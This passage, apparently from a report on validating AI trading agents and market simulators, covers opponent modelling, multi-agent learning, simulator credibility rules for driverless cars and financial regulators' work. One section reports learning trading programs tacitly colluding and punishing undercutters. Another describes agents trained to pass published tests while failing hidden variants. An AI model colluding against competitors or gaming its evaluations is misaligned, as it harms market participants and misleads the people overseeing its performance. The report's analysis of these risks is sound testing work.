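Wang and Wellman used this method in their spoofing study to work out how many traders would choose to use the order book. Using it was generally worthwhile when nobody spoofed. When Wang and Wellman added a spoofer and recalculated the equilibrium, fewer traders used the book, but in most of the markets some still did, so spoofing continued to work. Spoofing also generally reduced the traders' total gains from trade. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, by contrast, the traders who read the book had no alternative strategy, so their number could not fall.

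An equilibrium depends on the strategies that the analyst allows. If a trader learned to predict the varied quotes too, and made money against both designs, the equilibrium in the table would no longer hold. A method called policy-space response oracles expands the set of allowed strategies automatically. It trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against the current equilibrium, freezes it, adds it to the set and recalculates the equilibrium. PyMarketSim, which Mascioli, Wellman and colleagues released in 2024, includes this procedure for a simulated order book. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes PyMarketSim as a modernised version of MarketSim, where agents could change their strategic settings between trials.

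This only partly answers the objection about missing strategies, because the quality of each added strategy depends on the search that finds it. Real markets may also never reach an equilibrium. A firm can go bankrupt while the market adjusts, even if its agent would have been profitable at equilibrium.

### A varied population of opponents

A developer can also draw each training opponent from a pool of strategies. This resembles domain randomization, but varies the opponents instead of market parameters, and it discourages the agent from relying on one competitor's habits. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019) trained a market maker against different competitors, including one that adapted its prices. The developer should keep some opponents out of training to test the agent on unfamiliar strategies. Training against a varied pool of fixed strategies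 may not prepare the agent for an opponent that studies its behavior.

The mix of opponents can also change during a test. In *CrashGym* (2026), a simulated market crash for testing language-model agents, one participant chooses between two strategies, each with a probability of one half at first. The "Fundamental" strategy buys below the asset's value and sells above it, while "Trend" sells 160 lots and buys back 80, whatever the price. At each step the simulator tries both on copies of the exchange, compares their profits πᵢ at the next step, and updates the probabilities sᵢ in proportion to

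sᵢ × (1 + 0.001 × (πᵢ − the lower of the two profits)).

Profits are in half-ticks, so a fall of 2.5 ticks yields roughly 400 on 80 lots sold. If Trend earns 400 more than Fundamental, the probability that the participant uses Trend rises from 50% to 1.4/2.4, or 58%. After three such steps it is 73%. Falling prices therefore lead to more selling, and an agent that slows the fall also makes later selling less likely. However, this participant only switches between two strategies that the researchers wrote, so it could not discover a new way to exploit the agent.

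### Agents that learn at the same time

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together in one market, so each has to cope with opponents whose behaviour keeps changing. *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (2021) trained liquidity providers and liquidity takers together, and varied the mix of takers to study how the providers adapted. Such experiments need a lot of computing. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran both the market simulation and the learning on graphics processors. With ten agents of each of two types, training was 200 to 240 times as fast as in a version that simulated the market on ordinary processors, which makes repeated searches for weaknesses much more practical.

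Mohl and colleagues used a year of Amazon share orders from 2024 to train a market maker and an execution agent, which had to buy or sell a fixed quantity. The execution agent's costs were up to 0.2 ticks lower than those of evenly spaced trades, but it did worse against the learned market maker than against a standard one. An agent's test score can therefore depend on whether its counterparty has learned.

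None of the learned versions of the market maker made a net profit, and they lost about 0.2 ticks on average. The agent mostly learned not to trade, partly because the simulator cancelled its old orders at every step, so it kept losing its place in the queue. Most of the market's activity came from recorded orders, with 100 historical messages at each step, and the traders behind those orders could not adapt. The engineering is impressive, but the results are early evidence about how markets adapt.

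### When learning traders stop competing

Opponents that learn together may also become too easy to trade against. Suppose two market makers each earn $500 a day with a wide spread. If one narrows its spread, it earns $800 that day, but its rival then does the same and both earn $200 a day until the spreads widen again. The first to narrow its spread gains $300 once, then loses $300 on each later day. Undercutting therefore loses money if the rival keeps its spread narrow for two days before widening it again. Two programs could learn this from their profits, without communicating.

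Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed something similar in 2020 with simple learning programs that set prices for competing products. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. In a 2025 working paper on simulated financial markets, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that informed trading programs could also earn higher profits than they would under competition, without any agreement. Some did so through the threat of retaliation. In noisier markets, the programs all traded too cautiously because they had learned from bad luck to avoid aggressive strategies that would have been profitable.

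These simulations use fairly simple learners, so they don't establish how often real trading programs collude, but they do show that a market of learning agents isn't necessarily competitive. If the simulated market makers have settled on wide spreads, the agent under test can make a profit in simulation that it would lose to the first real competitor that undercuts it. A developer can check for this by holding the other agents fixed and training a new competitor against them to see whether undercutting is profitable. Forcing one trader to narrow its spread for a day, as in the 2020 experiment, would show whether the others punish it. If the agent under test joins in the punishment, its owner may also have a legal problem.

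### Training to the test

Developers adapt to the tests too. If a regulator published the 121 Flash Crash runs described earlier, a firm could train its agent on them. The agent might learn to recognise a seller that trades at 9% of the previous minute's volume and reduce its position in time, yet fail when the seller trades at 14%. Choosing whichever version of the agent scores best on the published runs would have much the same effect, even if the firm didn't intend to cheat.

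Testers can keep some scenarios and opponents hidden and replace them regularly. If an agent did much better on the published tests than on the hidden ones, that would suggest its developer had trained it specifically for the published ones. But RTS 6 leaves the design of the tests to the firm, so someone other than the agent's developers, perhaps the exchange or a separate team in the firm, would have to hold the hidden set.

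Hidden tests also become less reliable as firms retake them. If a poor agent has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a firm that submits 20 such versions, with independent results, has an 88% chance that at least one passes. The tester could limit the number of attempts or draw new scenarios for each one. Firms also can't reproduce a hidden test's result to check it. Publishing retired scenarios would at least let them dispute old results and learn from them. Training an agent to pass a best-response search is harder because the search builds a new opponent for each version of the agent, but a developer who knows the search algorithm could still learn to defeat it.

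No test before release can show what counterparties will discover afterwards, so the firm has to keep measuring. One useful measure is the agent's average profit per trade, valued at the market price ten seconds later. In the invented example, it falls from 0.80 ticks in the first week to 0.55 in the third. If ordinary price movements give the profit per trade a standard deviation of 5 ticks, and the trades are independent, the difference between two weeks of 10,000 trades each has a standard error of about 0.07 ticks. The fall of 0.25 ticks would be clear by the end of the third week, one week before the agent starts to lose money. A calmer market or a change in fees could produce a similar fall, so the firm would still need to find the cause.

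A fall like this should prompt a new best-response search and a retest in a simulator that includes the newly observed behaviour. Under the EU rules described earlier, a material change to the algorithm triggers retesting, but here the old test result is out of date even though the firm hasn't changed the code.

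## How can a market simulator be shown to be accurate enough?

Most of the tests described so far run in a simulator, and their results are useful only if the simulated traders respond to the agent roughly as real ones would. Developers of automated vehicles have the same problem with simulated roads. Their regulators now require evidence that a simulator can be trusted, but haven't agreed on a numerical threshold for accuracy.

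### What driving regulators ask for

As recently as 2022, Zhang, in *Simulation Verification & Validation*, found limited evidence from industry or universities on how to validate a driving simulator. That year's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, include a procedure called credibility assessment. (The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. The requirements below come from the 2022 text.)

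The manufacturer first states the simulator's purpose, the operating conditions it covers, its assumptions and the resulting limitations. The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use simulated results as evidence, but it doesn't certify the simulator as accurate in general.

The next step, verification, checks that the program does what its designers intended. The manufacturer tests the code, estimates numerical errors and changes the parameters slightly to find which ones affect the results most. Validation then compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as speed or when braking begins, sets an acceptable difference and shows that the simulator stays within it. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, but the manufacturer has to justify its own. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical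 tests.

The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty from the model's input data, parameters and structure. For structure, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches. The manufacturer works out how far this uncertainty could change the results and adds a safety margin where necessary. In a market simulator, structure is probably the largest source of uncertainty, because the developer's rules determine whether simulated liquidity providers withdraw in a crash, and more data from ordinary days won't show whether real ones would.

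Change control covers the simulator as well as the car. The manufacturer stores every simulator version it used for certification and must be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. Simulations with random elements must be repeatable. The manufacturer keeps this documentation in a "simulation handbook" and maintains the handbook for as long as it uses the simulator. After release, an annual report must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment.

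The regulation distinguishes open-loop tests, which correspond to historical replay in trading, from closed-loop tests, where simulated objects respond to the vehicle. But it mentions the interaction between road users only as an example of something a manufacturer might validate. For a market simulator, validating the response of other participants would have to be compulsory.

### The new UN rules

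The UN developed its rules alongside the EU's. UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022) combine simulation with track tests and real-world driving, and UNECE's *ADS* (2024) proposed turning the UN's later guidance into binding provisions on simulator credibility. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum includes countries from other continents.)

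The forum adopted the resulting rules on 24 June 2026. They require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules form UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026), and an identical set was added to a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. The secretary of the responsible working party, quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, expected January 2027, which seems more reliable.

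The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The draft guidance covers simulator credibility, and a refined version was scheduled for September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Participants at a workshop in May considered extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters they still had to agree on.

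### Repeating simulated tests on a track

A direct way to validate a driving simulator is to repeat its tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a virtual copy of part of a Californian test site. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They classed a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

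About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Across both safe groups, 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) were safe on the track. The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases, because a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the runs were independent. The percentages are imprecise, however. The 62.5% is based on only eight runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%.

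The one unsafe run among the simulated passes may matter more than the three simulated failures that turned out safe. If both percentages applied to all 1,294 cases, the real car would be unsafe in about 7.8% of them, nearly four times the simulated share, and most of those cases would have passed in simulation. That estimate is probably too high, since two thirds of the "safe" track runs came from cases chosen because they were close to failure. Still, a tester who repeats only the simulated failures on the track can't find out how many unsafe cases pass in simulation.

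Individual runs varied a lot. In one case, the car's closest approach was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five real runs. Fremont and colleagues then ran new simulations with the pedestrian timings measured on the track, but the real and simulated paths still differed much more than repeated simulations differed from each other. The researchers concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

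They used driving software from January 2019, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Later comparisons have used small model cars. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella reported in 2022 that many test results carried over from a virtual model car to the physical one, but important differences remained. In 2024, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues ran lane-keeping tests in two simulators and predicted a failure only when both agreed. This predicted failures in a digital twin of a physical model car better than either simulator did alone. Neither study involved real traffic. The two-simulator method would be easy to copy for markets, but agreement between two market simulators means little if both lack the same mechanism.

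### What realism metrics measure

Researchers usually judge a market simulator by comparing its output with recorded data. The catalogue by Vyetrenko and colleagues, mentioned earlier, includes well-known regularities in returns. Large price moves are more common than a normal distribution would predict, and volatile periods cluster together, although the direction of one return is little help in predicting the direction of the next. The catalogue also covers the timing and size of orders, as well as trading volume, which tends to be higher near the open and close.

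LOB-Bench, published in 2025 by Nagy, Frey and colleagues, applies such comparisons to generative models that produce streams of orders. For each statistic, such as the spread or the time between orders, it measures the distance between the real and generated distributions. Suppose the real spread is one tick 80% of the time and two ticks otherwise, while the simulated spread is one tick 70% of the time. One of its measures, the Wasserstein distance, is then 0.1 ticks, the average amount by which the simulated spreads would have to change to match the real ones. LOB-Bench also trains a neural network to distinguish real sequences from generated ones, and it compares impact curves. A basic impact curve is

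R(h) = average of ε × (m(t + h) − m(t)),

where m is the mid-price, h is the time since an order, and ε is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale.

These tests can reject a poor simulator, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that it responds realistically to a new agent. Historical replay gets a perfect score on all of them because its output is the recorded data, yet the traders in a replay don't respond to the agent at all.

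Impact curves describe what happens after an order, but like the square-root rule, they don't separate the effect of the order from the reason for it. Suppose that in two markets, prices rise by an average of one tick after a purchase. In the first, the purchase causes the whole rise. In the second, it causes only 0.2 ticks, and the other 0.8 is a rise that the buyers correctly predicted and that would have happened without them. Both markets have the same impact curve, so fitting a simulator to the curve doesn't establish which market it reproduces. Yet an agent that buys without such a prediction would move the price five times as far in the first market as in the second.

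Testing the response requires orders whose timing is unrelated to where the price is going. Recorded data contains few such orders, and a developer usually can't identify them.

### Backtests and later results

Another approach is to check whether agents that did well in testing continue to do well afterwards. In 2016, Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where users wrote and tested trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its user finished writing it. The Sharpe ratio in the original backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation of no more than about 0.16. Strategies that users had backtested more often showed a larger gap between backtested and later performance.

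Selection explains much of this. The best of 888 strategies with no skill would still have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 in a one-year backtest.

However, Wiecki and colleagues measured the later performance with a backtest too, using newer data. Their result is strong evidence that developers fit strategies to the past, but it doesn't measure the effect of the strategies' own orders.

More recent evaluations use live markets. In LiveTradeBench (2025), 21 language models managed portfolios for 50 days using live prices and news, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data. Models that ranked highly in general chat comparisons did not necessarily trade better. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025, gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and four of them made a loss.

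Such short trials are weak evidence of skill. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which would satisfy most investors, would be in profit after 17 days only about 59% of the time. The accounts were also far too small to show much about market impact. To validate a simulator with a live trial, a developer would have to publish the simulator's prediction for the same agent beforehand, including a range for the cost of each trade.

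### Why markets have no test track

Fremont and colleagues could let a car hit a dummy, but a trading firm can't test how other traders react to a large order without affecting real people. It can connect its agent to an exchange's test system to check how orders are processed, but the traders whose reactions matter are all in the live market, where a large test order changes the prices other people get. If a firm sold 5% of a share's daily volume just to observe the reaction, a pension fund selling at the same time would receive less for its shares. A regulator might also ask whether the firm was manipulating the price.

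Small orders do little harm, but their effects are hard to measure. With the square-root rule and the figures used earlier, a firm needs about 10,000 day-long orders, each for 1% of daily volume, to estimate their average impact to within 10%. Orders a tenth of that size move the price by only 6.3 basis points, so the firm needs 100,000 of them. Either way, the orders add up to a hundred days of the whole market's volume. Completing each order in a tenth of a day would cut the number needed tenfold, because the price has less time to move for other reasons.

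Developers can use natural experiments instead of placing test orders. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Those orders weren't based on a forecast, so the price movements are better evidence of impact than those around ordinary trades. A developer with the records could enter the same orders into a simulator and compare the simulated price movements with the real ones. But accidents like this are rare, and other traders may react differently once they realise that a program has gone wrong. Planned changes can be useful too. Between 2016 and 2018, US regulators widened the minimum price step for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares and kept a control group, so a developer could check whether a simulator predicts the change in spreads and depth.

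A firm's own execution records are probably the best starting point, since they link each child order to the large order it belonged to. They have the same problem as impact curves, because traders choose when to trade and may abandon an order when the price moves against them. The firm can reduce this problem by randomizing small decisions. If it delays a random half of its orders by ten minutes, the difference between the two groups' price changes over those ten minutes shows the orders' effect. The records still cover only the order sizes and market conditions in which the firm has traded.

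Paper trading, where the agent sees live prices but its orders never reach the exchange, is useful for checking data feeds and forecasts. It can't test how the agent's orders would move prices, and the firm has to guess whether the agent's resting orders would have been filled.

The most direct substitute is to increase the agent's size in stages. Before each stage, the firm freezes the agent and the simulator and records the range of costs predicted at the next size. It continues only if the actual cost falls within that range. This procedure is sensible, but it can miss a threshold. In the earlier example, ten market makers all leave when the price falls by 0.5%, so none leave after a sale that lowers it by 0.4%. Under the square-root rule, a sale only 56% larger reaches the threshold and empties the order book. The earlier stages would have given no warning, and the firm would have discovered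 the threshold only by causing the crash.

### What financial authorities have done

Financial regulators haven't gone as far as the EU's vehicle rules, which include a procedure for showing that a test environment is realistic. RTS 6 has no comparable procedure for a firm's test environment.

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, was developing a simulator with the Alan Turing Institute and planned to release it as open source, according to The TRADE's *Trading industry taking increasingly quantitative approach to market testing*. Robert Graumans, a data scientist at the AFM, explained that to prove manipulation, a regulator has to show that other traders acted differently because of what one trader did. A simulator can provide evidence of this only if its simulated traders respond realistically.

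The same article describes CDS Plus, a service trialled by the London Stock Exchange Group and the software company Simudyne. It offered member firms 12 models of simulated traders, including fast traders, momentum traders and arbitrageurs. CDS Plus was meant to test how well a strategy performed, while the exchange's existing service tested whether a program could communicate with its systems. Scott Bradley of the exchange hoped it would become a "gold standard" for algorithm testing, including tests aligned with RTS 6. The article gives no figures on accuracy, and it is unclear whether either project went into regular use.

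The AFM's other work may be more helpful for validation. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the AFM had been working with the University of Oxford since 2021 to study how trading algorithms respond to various triggers. In the resulting paper, Cartea, Graumans and colleagues used 16 weeks of orders for four shares in Amsterdam, with identifiers for each algorithm, to predict the direction, price and size of new orders. Only about a third of the registered liquidity providers in the most heavily traded share behaved like market makers. A simulator that gives every liquidity provider the same market-making rule would therefore be wrong about most of them. The data cover only existing behaviour, so they can't show how the algorithms would react to an agent unlike any they have encountered.

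The US Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2 of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance on model-risk management, the practice by which banks check that their models are fit for use. A bank that builds a trading agent on a language model therefore can't rely on that guidance when validating the agent. The exclusion could also affect the simulator if it is generative, like the models in LOB-Bench.

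### Reporting one claim

Developers can do better without waiting for regulators. The EU procedure's most useful idea is that accuracy depends on purpose, so a simulator report should support one named claim. The table lists the minimum the report should state, with invented results for a share with 2% daily volatility.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Selling 1% of daily volume in 40 minutes lowers the price by less than 30 basis points on average |
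| Conditions | Ordinary trading, with no halt and no withdrawal by liquidity providers |
| Versions | Stored copies of the agent, simulator, data and random seeds |
| Match with recorded data | Spread, depth, volume and volatility within stated limits on days not used to build the simulator |
| Evidence on responses | 2,000 live sales of 0.2% of daily volume at random times: 8.9 basis points predicted, 9.4 measured, standard error 1.4 |
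| Extrapolation | The claimed size is five times the size tested |
| Expiry | Any material change to the agent or simulator, or live costs outside the predicted range |

The evidence in the example is not strong enough for its claim. The square-root rule scales the measured 9.4 basis points up to 21 for the larger sale, well below 30. But if the measurement is too low by two standard errors, the figure rises to 27, and if impact also grows with an exponent of 0.6, as in the Citigroup data, instead of 0.5, it reaches 32. The firm should therefore reduce the claim to 0.8% of daily volume, where the same cautious calculation gives 28, or collect more evidence at larger sizes. The 2,000 sales do not support any claim about a flash crash, because the stated conditions exclude the withdrawal of liquidity providers.
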